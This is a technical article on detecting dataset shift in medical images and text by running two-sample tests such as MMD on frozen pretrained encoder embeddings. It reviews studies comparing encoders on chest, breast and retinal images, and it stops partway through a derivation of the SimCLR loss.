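# Pretrained encoder embeddings for detecting shift in image and text data

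## What it means to test for shift in an embedding space

Dataset shift is a difference between the data on which developers validated a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. It can lower the model's accuracy without causing a visible fault, so developers would discover the decline only by comparing predictions with the correct answers. Shift detection instead looks for a change in the data themselves. For images and text, a common method is to pass every input through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. A statistical test then compares the embeddings of recent inputs with those of older ones.

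A hospital might use a classifier to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The developers measured its accuracy on a few thousand labelled images, which serve as the reference set. New images arrive daily without labels. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) note in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that data collected after deployment lack ground-truth annotations, which makes performance difficult or impossible to assess. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring them after release.

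Some programmes use substitutes for the missing labels. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry, for example, compares a model's outputs with labels taken from radiologists' reports, and adds patient and exam metadata. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) points out that such a registry can detect a change in performance but cannot attribute it to a cause, because it does not measure whether the images changed. A test on the inputs measures this and needs no labels.

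A test for shift works on sets of inputs. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) separates window-level detection, which compares a batch of observations with a reference set, from sample-level detection, which scores how unusual each observation is on its own. Many shifts contain no unusual images, so sample-level detection can miss them. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) describes an eye-screening model, validated on a diverse population, that a hospital then uses mostly on one ethnic group. Each new image resembles some image in the validation data and only the proportions of ethnic groups have changed, so an outlier detector has no unusual images to flag.

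### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs X, written P(X), changes while the relation between inputs and their correct labels Y, written P(Y|X), stays the same. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones while the diagnostic rules stay the same.

An acquisition shift is a covariate shift caused by the scanner, staining, protocol or image processing. Castro and colleagues imagine a research team that collects brain scans on a 3-tesla MRI machine and then deploys its model in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines, whose images differ in quality even for identical brains. A subpopulation shift is a covariate shift in who or what is recorded. In the same example, the research cohort consists mostly of older people, and brains vary in size and appearance with age. The age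 difference also changes how common each tumour type is, so moving a model from the laboratory to the clinic can cause several shifts at once.

Prevalence shift is a change in how common each label is, P(Y), while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays fixed. The standard example is an outbreak that raises the share of infected patients. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) then changes too, so the same shadow on a lung is more likely to be pneumonia during an outbreak. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) gives P(Y|X) as the fixed quantity, but the method it uses to estimate prevalence relies on P(X|Y) being fixed.

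Semantic shift is a change in the content of the images or texts, rather than in how they were recorded. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of COVID-19 pneumonia appearing where a model's developers had expected bacterial pneumonia. Semantic shift overlaps with the other types of shift, because a new disease changes the inputs and usually the labels too.

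Detecting a change in P(Y|X), called concept shift or concept drift, requires labels, so no test on inputs alone can do it. For example, if a new guideline changes which patients count as diseased, P(Y|X) changes but the images may stay the same.

### Why pixels and words make poor test material

A two-sample test decides whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Statisticians have many such tests for single numbers, but an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a million numbers, and most of their variation is irrelevant to the comparison. For example, nearly every pixel changes if the patient stands a centimetre to the left. Tests that rely on distances between observations also lose power (the ability to detect a real difference) as the number of dimensions grows. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines this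 loss.

Word counts have a similar defect. They treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as unrelated, and they ignore word order. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) compared representations for drift tests and found that weighted word counts did worst and embeddings from the language model BERT did best.

A pretrained encoder converts an image or text into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and inputs with similar content tend to lie close together. In *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2019) ran two-sample tests on representations that a network had learned from auxiliary data. On audio, photographs and three-dimensional brain scans, their tests cut the rate of missed differences by up to 35 percentage points compared with established kernel and classifier tests.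 The hospital also doesn't need to train anything, because it can freeze the weights of an existing encoder and use it as the monitoring encoder. This encoder can be an entirely different network from the monitored model, which is the deployed classifier whose performance the hospital wants to protect.

### How encoders learn

What an embedding retains depends on the task the encoder learned to solve. Six kinds of training recur in work on shift detection.

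Supervised ImageNet training is the oldest of these training methods. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show, and the usual version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. After the network has learned to predict the category, its developers remove the final layer, which produces the category scores, and use the output of the layer beneath as the embedding. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the embedding has 2,048 numbers. It tends to retain information that helps separate the categories, but the training doesn't require the network to retain anything else.

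Contrastive training is a form of self-supervised training because it uses no labels. The best-known version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each image in a batch, for instance by cropping and changing colours. The encoder turns each copy into an embedding, and a small additional network, the projector, maps the embedding to a second vector. Training makes the two vectors from one image more similar to each other and less similar to vectors from other images. A linear classifier on the resulting embeddings reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a supervised ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues found that the combination of alterations was critical to this result. The alterations also determine which differences between images the encoder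 learns to suppress.

Self-distillation, of which DINO is the main example, uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. They receive different crops of the same image, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. Because the method doesn't use other images as negative examples, the two networks could match trivially by giving every image the same output. To prevent this, DINO recentres and sharpens the teacher's outputs.

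Masked reconstruction hides much of each image, often three quarters of its small square patches, and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. The target is the image itself, so the objective does not require two altered copies of an image to have matching embeddings. RETFound, a publicly available encoder for photographs of the retina, was trained this way.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained to match images with their captions. One encoder embeds images and another embeds captions, and training pulls each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. As a result, properties that captions tend to mention are well represented. BiomedCLIP was trained the same way on fifteen million image-text pairs from the scientific literature.

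Language modelling trains a network to predict words from their context. BERT fills in hidden words in a passage, while the models behind chatbots predict the next word. Users commonly average the vectors of a text's words and word fragments to get a single vector for the whole text. Sentence encoders go through another round of training that moves the vectors of related sentences closer together. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) used one such encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, to detect drift. This encoder turns a sentence or paragraph into 384 numbers.

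Two encoders can arrange the same images very differently. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared each chest radiograph's ten nearest neighbours in the embeddings of two public models and found an average overlap of only 0.091. The overlap was 0.062 to 0.100 between models trained on the same labels from different random seeds, but 0.411 to 0.802 between pairs trained by self-distillation, masked reconstruction or contrastive learning. Yet classifiers for 14 chest findings kept 0.987 of their original performance when transferred from one model to another by a linear mapping between their embeddings. The models evidently encode much of the same information but place images at different distances from each other, so the choice of encoder can affect any test based on distances.

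### The test, step by step

In 2018, Lipton and others presented black box shift detection, an early method that shrinks the data before testing for shift. It runs the test on a classifier's predictions. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) generalized this approach by combining several ways of reducing an image to a few numbers with several two-sample tests, working mainly with small images of digits and everyday objects. Later work kept the same two steps but used large pretrained encoders for the reduction. Roschewitz and colleagues use the following version.

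1. Embed. The frozen encoder turns every image in the reference set, and every image in the current window of new data, into a vector.
2. Reduce, if necessary. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and the test keeps only the leading ones. Roschewitz and colleagues keep 32.
3. Compute a statistic, a single number for how far apart the two sets of vectors lie.
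4. Calibrate by permutation. Pool the two sets, deal the vectors at random into an "old" and a "new" group of the original sizes, and recompute the statistic. Many repetitions show what values arise when the grouping means nothing. The p-value is the share of groupings, the real one included, whose statistic is at least as large as the observed value.

The shuffling has to keep related samples together. Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole mammography exams, each consisting of four images of one patient, because treating the four images as independent would have produced too many false alarms.

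The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two vectors. For m old embeddings x and n new embeddings y, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

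The first term is the average similarity among old embeddings, the second is the average among new ones, and the third is twice the average similarity across the two sets. If the old and new embeddings come from the same distribution, the three terms roughly cancel.

For example, suppose an encoder outputs a single number, the old embeddings are 0 and 1, the new ones are 2 and 3, and the kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−(a−b)²/2). The two embeddings in each set are one unit apart, so their similarity is exp(−0.5), or about 0.607. The four cross pairs have similarities of 0.135 (0 and 2), 0.011 (0 and 3), 0.607 (1 and 2) and 0.135 (1 and 3), which average 0.222. The estimate is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

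To judge whether 0.77 is large, we compare it with the values from the other ways of splitting the four points into two pairs. There are only two others. Setting 0 and 2 against 1 and 3 gives about −0.64, and setting 0 and 3 against 1 and 2 gives about −0.12. (An unbiased estimate of a quantity near zero will sometimes be negative.) The real grouping has the largest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3, the smallest possible with two points in each sample. Samples of equal size need at least four points each to pass the conventional 5% threshold, since four points on each side allow 35 distinct splits and a smallest p-value of about 0.03.

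The kernel's width must also be chosen. If it is too narrow, all embeddings look unrelated, and if it is too wide, they all look alike. A common rule sets the width from the median distance between embeddings.

A permutation test controls the risk of a false alarm for one comparison. A hospital that tests a fresh window every week at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about every twenty weeks even if nothing changes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for data that arrives continuously. At each step, the monitor forms a hypothesis about the direction of change from past data, scores the next input against the average score of a calibration set, and adds the result to the accumulated evidence of a shift. It limits how often false alarms occur over time, and 30 calibration examples were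 enough for effective control in the paper's experiments. The method is motivated by a trade-off between speed and coverage that also affects an MMD test with a fixed encoder and kernel. A measure designed for one expected shift detects it quickly but can miss others, while a broad measure detects more kinds of shift but takes longer to detect each one.

### Other tests

A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell old data from new, then checks it on held-out examples. Accuracy reliably above chance means the old and new data differ. The classifier can work on frozen embeddings or directly on the images. Koch and colleagues trained theirs on retinal images, and with 500 training images it detected shifts in image quality and in patients' other illnesses every time. A shift in patients' sex, which people cannot see in such photographs, took 30,000 training images to reach a detection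 rate of 0.79. Each new comparison requires training a new classifier.

The Fréchet distance summarises each set of embeddings by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, as if both sets were Gaussian, and computes

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

In the four-point example, the spreads are equal and the means are 0.5 and 2.5, so d² is 4. Because d² has no built-in threshold, using it as a test also requires permutation or a similar calibration. d² is zero for any two sets with equal means and covariances, even if their distributions have different shapes.

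An output-based test compares the probabilities that the monitored model assigns to each class on old and new data, without using the monitoring encoder. It usually applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to one class at a time. Because each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm, a Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of classes.

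### From embeddings back to inputs

A fixed encoder applied to two identical input distributions produces identical embedding distributions. If the embedding distributions differ, the input distributions must therefore differ too. But an encoder can map many different inputs to the same vector, so the input distribution can change while the embedding distribution stays the same.

Suppose an encoder for pictures of circles and squares keeps shape and discards brightness, so that every circle becomes 0 and every square becomes 1. The reference set is half circles and half squares, all dim. After someone adjusts the camera, the new pictures have the same mix of shapes but are all bright. Both sets of embeddings are half zeros and half ones, so the true MMD between them is zero under any kernel, however many pictures are collected. A monitored model that depends on brightness could fail on every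 new picture without an alarm. If the camera had stayed the same and the share of circles had risen to 80%, the same test would have detected the change from a modest sample.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculated that they would be exceedingly unlikely without an adversary. That is less reassuring for encoders trained to ignore particular changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) credits self-supervised representations with reducing sensitivity to shifts in P(X) by learning invariant encodings. This invariance helps a classifier, but it may remove the signal a monitor needs, and a new scanner setting is enough to cause this.

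Later steps of the pipeline can also lose information. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and a shift may lie along one of the others. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in the weight of their tails. Gaussian kernels avoid this problem because they are characteristic, which means that the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Even then, a test on a small sample can miss a real difference, so a high p-value is weak evidence that the embeddings have the same distribution and even weaker evidence that the inputs do.

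An alarm is evidence of a shift in the inputs only if the old and new embeddings come from the same version of the encoder, with the same resizing and intensity scaling beforehand. Otherwise, a software update can produce a difference between identical images. At a 5% threshold, one comparison in twenty will also raise an alarm by chance when nothing has changed. A genuine alarm means that the inputs have shifted, but not necessarily that the monitored model now performs worse. Dolin and colleagues therefore set up two tests, one for a change in the data and one for a drop in performance beyond a tolerance fixed in advance. The second test needs labels.

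## Five encoders compared on chest, breast and retinal images

Roschewitz and colleagues measured how the choice of monitoring encoder affects shift detection in medical images. They released the work as a preprint, then published it in 2025 at MICCAI, a medical image computing conference. The preprint includes an extra dataset and two extra encoders, while the published version gives the exact size of each simulated shift.

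### The experiment

The images came from four collections. PadChest contains chest X-rays from Spain, taken with two makes of scanner. The RSNA Pneumonia dataset, which only the preprint uses, contains chest X-rays that expert radiologists relabelled for signs of pneumonia. EMBED contains mammograms from six scanners in the United States. Roschewitz and colleagues also pooled three public retinal datasets from the United States, India and France, with images ranging from high-quality photographs to phone snapshots.

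They trained a ResNet-50 as the monitored model for each kind of image. The chest model detects pneumonia, the breast model sorts mammograms into four classes of tissue density, and the retinal model detects diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) serious enough for referral.

They simulated shifts by drawing new images from the same collections in altered proportions. The published comparison of detectors used these changes:

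| Dataset | What changed | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Images with pneumonia | 4% | 20% |
| PadChest | Images of women | 51% | 25% |
| PadChest | Images from Philips scanners | 42% | 25% |
| EMBED | Shares of the four density classes | 7, 37, 47, 7% | 15, 35, 35, 15% |
| EMBED | Images from the most common scanner | 79% | 55% |
| Retina | Shares of the three source datasets | 4, 9, 87% | 5, 30, 65% |

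Five ResNet-50 encoders produced the embeddings. One had random weights and served as a baseline, and another was trained on ImageNet with supervision. A third was the encoder inside the monitored model, which started from ImageNet weights and was then trained on the medical task. The other two were trained with SimCLR, one on ImageNet and the other on medical images of the same kind as the test data. The preprint adds RETFound for the retinal images.

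Roschewitz and colleagues ran the MMD test on 32 principal components with a Gaussian kernel and compared it with an output-based test. The reference sets held 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography exams of four images each. The new samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 images, or from 50 to 250 exams for mammography. Roschewitz and colleagues repeated every test 200 times with fresh samples and counted how often it found a shift at the 5% level. With 200 repeats, chance alone can easily move a detection rate near 50% by three or four percentage points, so small differences between encoders could be due to chance.

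When Roschewitz and colleagues drew new samples without any shift, most tests raised an alarm about 5% of the time, as intended. The output-based test on EMBED did so somewhat more often. They attribute the excess to the imbalance between density classes, which makes small samples vary, but a well-calibrated test should allow for that variation. Another possible cause is that the four images in an exam usually have similar density. The MMD test allows for this by shuffling whole exams, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't shuffle and may have treated the images as independent.

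### Embeddings for covariate shift, outputs for prevalence shift

In their reply to the MICCAI reviewers, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the following detection rates for 1,000 new PadChest images:

| Test | Prevalence shift | Gender shift | Scanner shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based | 100% | 5% | 75% | 60% |
| MMD, SimCLR ImageNet embeddings | 65% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

In the preprint, the output-based test detected fewer than 5% of gender shifts on chest X-rays. This is no better than the false-alarm rate, so the test essentially could not detect the shift. The pneumonia model evidently produced similar distributions of probabilities for men and women. With 250 new mammography exams, the output-based test detected 25% of scanner shifts, while MMD tests with any of the trained encoders detected at least 80%.

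Prevalence shifts gave the opposite result. MMD tests generally detected fewer than half of them, although the SimCLR ImageNet encoder reached 65% in the table above. A rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20% changes the diagnosis in only about 16 of every 100 images, and signs of pneumonia are a small part of what varies between chest X-rays. The monitored model's output, by contrast, directly estimates the quantity that changed.

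The encoders with self-supervised training were best at detecting subtle covariate shifts. They detected 85% of gender shifts with 250 new chest X-rays and 100% with 1,000. The most informative comparison is between the two ImageNet encoders, which share an architecture and training photographs and differ mainly in whether training used labels. The advantage of the self-supervised one, SimCLR, therefore probably comes from its training method. Roschewitz and colleagues explain that a pneumonia model concentrates on features of pneumonia, while a self-supervised encoder also retains information about characteristics such as gender and scanner. SimCLR embeddings reflect scanner differences even though the training makes an encoder less sensitive to some changes in appearance.

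One reviewer asked whether these embeddings might miss some covariates entirely, since the size of the detected shift varied between encoders. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the self-supervised encoders had outperformed the supervised ones in every covariate scenario. This is a good reason to prefer them for detecting changes in gender and scanner, but it doesn't show how well they would detect changes that weren't simulated.

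The same reviewer asked why a hospital shouldn't just monitor its labels and metadata, such as patients' ages and scanner models. The reply was that labels can take weeks to arrive, as with cancer biopsies, and that metadata show changes only in the attributes someone has recorded. Metadata also can't show a prevalence shift. Both points are fair, though a hospital that records the scanner model could detect the scanner shifts in this experiment without an encoder.

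### General and medical encoders

The SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet detected shifts about as often as the encoders trained on medical images, and in some cases more often. Roschewitz and colleagues call this perhaps surprising. It is also convenient for hospitals because, according to the released code, the ImageNet weights can be downloaded, whereas training the mammography encoder takes a couple of days.

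However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training images. Roschewitz and colleagues trained the medical encoders themselves but used an ImageNet encoder trained by another developer, so the encoders may also differ in the number of training images, the length of training and the alterations that SimCLR applied. The ImageNet encoder could have done better because the medical encoders were trained less well, rather than because photographs are better training images. Nobody has tested this by training both kinds of encoder with the same procedure on equal numbers of images.

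ImageNet's variety may also help. An encoder trained to distinguish photographs of very different scenes may learn a wider range of textures and shapes than one trained only on mammograms, and texture could matter for detecting a new scanner. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), a radiology resident named the scanner as the main source of diversity among chest X-rays and said that texture varies by manufacturer. This is one person's opinion, and it doesn't explain the good results on gender. Roschewitz and colleagues did not vary the diversity of the training images, so this explanation is untested too.

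How scanner information is arranged within the embedding could be equally important. If images from two scanners differ along a few directions in which embeddings vary strongly, the reduction to 32 components keeps those directions and the MMD test can easily find the difference. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), researchers took embeddings of blood cell images, removed the three directions along which scanners differed most, retrained a simple classifier on what remained and tested it across scanners. Its score rose by between 0.126 and 0.145 with three general encoders, but by only 0.01 to 0.05 with DinoBloom, an encoder specialised in blood cells, and by about zero with BiomedCLIP. General encoders thus seem to store much of the scanner difference in a few directions that the classifier had partly relied on. The experiment measured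 classification on another kind of image, and nobody has yet repeated it with the SimCLR encoders for chest X-rays or mammograms.

Research on synthetic images supports the use of general encoders. Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, trained sixteen image generators on CT, MRI and X-ray data. They ranked the generators by the Fréchet distance between real and synthetic images, using eleven encoders. Seven were trained on ImageNet and four on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million annotated CT, MRI and ultrasound exams. The ImageNet encoders mostly agreed with each other and with medical specialists. On chest X-rays, they ranked the four generators in the same order as the radiologists. The RadImageNet encoders gave inconsistent rankings, and on liver CT they placed the specialists' favourite among the worst, although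 RadImageNet includes about 300,000 CT scans.

Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to detect disease may focus on small regions and so work poorly for assessing whole images. That might explain the results with RadImageNet, which involves training on labels, but not those with a medical SimCLR encoder, which was trained without them. They also report a significant correlation between the distances from one self-supervised ImageNet encoder and the specialists' ratings, but the p-value of 0.064 misses their 5% threshold. Agreement with human judgement is also a doubtful standard for a shift monitor, which should detect changes that people overlook.

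Some evidence also favours specialised features. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) describes a distance based on radiomic features, which are predefined measurements of properties such as intensity and texture. This distance was better than those based on ImageNet and RadImageNet networks at detecting out-of-distribution images and corruptions that lower performance, and it was more stable on small samples. But radiomic features aren't learned, so this result doesn't show that training an encoder on medical images helps.

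Results from classification studies are mixed. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) froze 15 encoders, trained a simple classifier on each and tested it on mammograms from other datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder for everyday images, averaged 0.677 for cancer, but only 0.626 after further training on EMBED mammograms. MaMA, which was trained on mammograms paired with text, did best for cancer, at 0.718. In this benchmark, training on more mammograms alone didn't reliably improve an encoder, and the encoders also trained on text did best on average.

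For retinal images, *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) finds that RETFound has an advantage only in grading diabetic retinopathy, the hardest of the tasks, and that smaller general-purpose networks suffice for the rest. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior* (2025) reports that RETFound's training data included 1.4 million non-medical photographs from ImageNet, along with about 900,000 retinal photographs and 730,000 retinal scans. RETFound also differs from the SimCLR encoders in architecture and training objective, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of training on retinal images.

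An encoder that classifies images well at a new hospital may still be poor at detecting shift. It might classify well because it registers the hospital's scanner only weakly, which would make a scanner change harder to detect. Medical training doesn't seem to remove this information, though. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the embeddings of five encoders, three of them trained on mammograms, and could still see which dataset the images came from in every plot. The comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues remains the most direct evidence that a general encoder can be enough for shift detection.

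### Combining the two tests

Because the two tests detect different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues run both. For a monitored model with C classes, the output-based test gives C p-values and the MMD test gives one. The combined detector raises an alarm if any of these p-values is below 0.05/(C + 1). This threshold is about 0.017 for pneumonia, which has two classes, and 0.01 for breast density, which has four. On 1,000 PadChest images, the combined detector averaged close to 100% across the prevalence, gender and scanner shifts.

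The stricter threshold can miss faint shifts. A scanner shift with an MMD p-value of 0.03 would raise an alarm if the MMD test were used alone, with a threshold of 0.05, but not in combination. A reviewer objected that one of the single tests beat the combination in several cases, so the paper should not call the combination best overall. Roschewitz and colleagues answered that they meant the highest average across shifts. This is a sensible standard for a hospital that doesn't know what will change, but the average depends on which shifts the experimenters include.

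The correction is stricter than necessary for two-class models. The two probabilities add up to one, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives the same result for both classes. Counting the two tests as one would raise the threshold from 0.017 to 0.025 without adding false alarms.

### Identifying the type of shift

An alarm from the combined detector doesn't show what kind of shift occurred, and the right response depends on the kind. In an appendix to the preprint, Roschewitz and colleagues raised the share of pneumonia in PadChest from 3% to 20%. This worsened the model's calibration, the agreement between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequency of disease. A standard correction for prevalence shift restored it. When they instead raised the share of images from Philips scanners from 40% to 90%, calibration also worsened, but the same correction made it much worse.

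They therefore propose a procedure that distinguishes between prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two without labels for the new data. For example, a reference set might contain 2,000 chest X-rays, 80 of which (4%) show pneumonia.

1. Run the combined detector and continue only if it finds a shift.
2. Estimate how common each class is in the new data. The method, called class probability matching, looks for a weight $w_i$ for each class i that satisfies

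$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}\frac{\hat p(i\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,\hat p(j\mid x)}\approx \hat P_{\text{ref}}(Y=i)$$

Here m is the number of new images and $\hat p(i\mid x)$ is the monitored model's probability of class i for image x. The weight is the new share of the class divided by its old share. If a perfect model finds pneumonia in 20% of the new images and the reference share is 4%, the weight for pneumonia is 0.20/0.04 = 5. The procedure then resamples the reference set so that 20% of its images show pneumonia, and compares its embeddings with those of the new data. If they no longer differ significantly, the procedure reports a prevalence shift. If they still differ, a covariate shift is present, and the procedure compares the model's outputs on the two sets to check whether prevalence has changed too. If the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do, it reports a mixed shift.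 Otherwise it reports covariate shift alone.

With 500 new images, or 250 mammography exams, Roschewitz and colleagues correctly identified, on average, 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts, and 75% of mixtures of gender and prevalence shift.

The fourth step treats the absence of a significant difference as evidence that only prevalence has changed, but the resampling weakens the test. The preprint describes the resampling as undersampling, which discards images from the overrepresented class. To reach 20% pneumonia in the example, the procedure must keep all 80 images with pneumonia and only 320 of the 1,920 without. This shrinks the reference set from 2,000 images to 400, so the test could miss a moderate covariate shift. The smaller sample may contribute to the lower accuracy on mixed shifts, though Roschewitz and colleagues did not examine this.

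A second difficulty is that the prevalence estimate assumes each class looks the same as before, which may not be true under covariate shift. Suppose a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier, and the model gives them higher probabilities of pneumonia. The estimated prevalence then rises even though the actual prevalence hasn't. Resampling the reference set to match this estimate brings the model's outputs on it closer to those on the new images. If the difference disappears, the procedure reports a mixed shift, although only the scanner has changed. A reviewer pointed out that a real change in labels can be hard to tell from a model that generalises poorly, and Roschewitz and colleagues replied that this is why they use embeddings as well as outputs. The embeddings help separate pure prevalence shift from the other types, but the choice between covariate and mixed shift still depends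 on the outputs. The 87% accuracy suggests that this confusion was uncommon in the simulated cases.

Another reviewer thought the value of identifying the shift was unproven, because the paper did not test any method of correcting it. The calibration example in the preprint partly answers this, but the experimenters already knew which shift they had created. They did not use the procedure to choose a correction and then measure the improvement. The procedure also can't tell an acquisition shift from a subpopulation shift, although the two call for different investigations. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding metadata to distinguish them.

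All three reviewers also said that the method combined existing techniques or had limited novelty. The reviewer who had first recommended rejection recommended acceptance after the reply, and the conference accepted the paper.

### Why MMD did worse in an earlier retinal study

Koch and colleagues found that MMD was weaker than a classifier two-sample test on retinal images. They compared these two tests and an output-based test using 130,486 photographs from Californian clinics. In one experiment, the reference data included images of adequate, good and excellent quality, while the new data included only those of adequate quality. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, the classifier test always detected the change, and the MMD test detected it 42% of the time.

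Koch and colleagues' MMD test used a deep kernel, in which a neural network learns the similarity function from the old and new images, rather than a frozen pretrained encoder. Training adjusts the network to maximize the MMD between small batches. They suspect that this is harder to do well than training an ordinary classifier, for which researchers have long experience with suitable settings. A frozen encoder avoids the problem because it needs no training for each comparison.

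Because of memory limits, they also shrank the images for the MMD test from 512 by 512 pixels to 96 by 96. To check whether this explained the gap, they ran the classifier test on the small images too. It still detected the quality shift 98% of the time, so resolution was not the main reason for the gap.

The two studies also got different results for gender shifts, which may be because they used different types of images. Roschewitz and colleagues needed only 250 chest X-rays, which show breast tissue and the size of the ribcage, to detect most gender shifts. Koch and colleagues used retinal photographs, which have no such visible signs of sex. Their classifier test needed 30,000 training images, and their other two tests failed altogether. Roschewitz and colleagues did not simulate a gender shift on retinal images, so it is unknown whether their encoders would detect one.

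The two studies' results are compatible. Koch and colleagues showed that one trained version of MMD did worse than a classifier, and Roschewitz and colleagues showed that MMD on frozen embeddings can detect several covariate shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues left out classifier tests because they require training. A hospital choosing between a classifier test and MMD on frozen embeddings would need a comparison of the two on the same images, which neither study made.

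### Simulated shifts and unmeasured harm

Roschewitz and colleagues created every shift in their experiments by resampling an existing collection, which changed the proportions of the kinds of image already present in the reference data. This is a demanding test in one respect, since an entirely new kind of image is often easier to detect. Koch and colleagues, for example, needed only 100 training images and at most about 200 test images to detect photographs too poor to interpret, which were absent from the reference data. But real changes may be gradual, affect several attributes at once or involve an attribute that no dataset records.

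The simulated shifts can also include changes other than the ones they are named for. Changing the mix of retinal datasets changes the patients' countries as well as the cameras, so the acquisition shift may include a subpopulation shift. PadChest's scanner label gives only the manufacturer, and *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* notes that devices from one manufacturer may process images differently. A high detection rate shows that the embeddings changed with the label, but the scanner may not be the only reason.

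All the encoders except RETFound were ResNet-50s, so the ranking might change with another architecture. When Koch and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 in their classifier test with a network of four convolutional layers, detection of the quality shift with 500 test images fell from 100% to 18%. It is unclear how far this result applies to frozen encoders, which don't have to be trained on a limited sample for each comparison.

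Apart from the calibration example, Roschewitz and colleagues did not measure whether the shifts they detected harmed the monitored models. Koch and colleagues compared their retinal model's performance across groups of patients, and their results show that how easily a shift can be detected is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The change in patients' sex was the hardest to detect, and it would have mattered little because the model's sensitivity (the share of referable cases it found) was 0.66 for both men and women. Sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, although the lowest figure came from a group with only 261 test images.

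Patients with other eye diseases were easy to detect as a group. The model was less accurate at assigning the five grades of retinopathy for these patients than for the others (0.84 against 0.87), but its sensitivity was higher (0.82 against 0.58). A hospital that began to receive more of them would get an alarm even though its model would be finding a larger share of the patients who needed referral.

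## Changes that encoders are trained to ignore

Roschewitz and colleagues found that SimCLR embeddings reflect scanner changes even though SimCLR trains encoders to ignore some changes to an image. The shifts that a test with such an encoder can miss depend partly on which alterations the developers applied during training and how completely the encoder learned to ignore them.

### How training produces invariance

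SimCLR's alterations are random crops, flips, colour distortion and blur, and a batch of N images yields 2N altered copies. The encoder and projector turn copy i into a vector $z_i$. If copy j comes from the same image, Chen and colleagues define the loss for the pair as

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}=-\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}{\tau}+\log\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)$$

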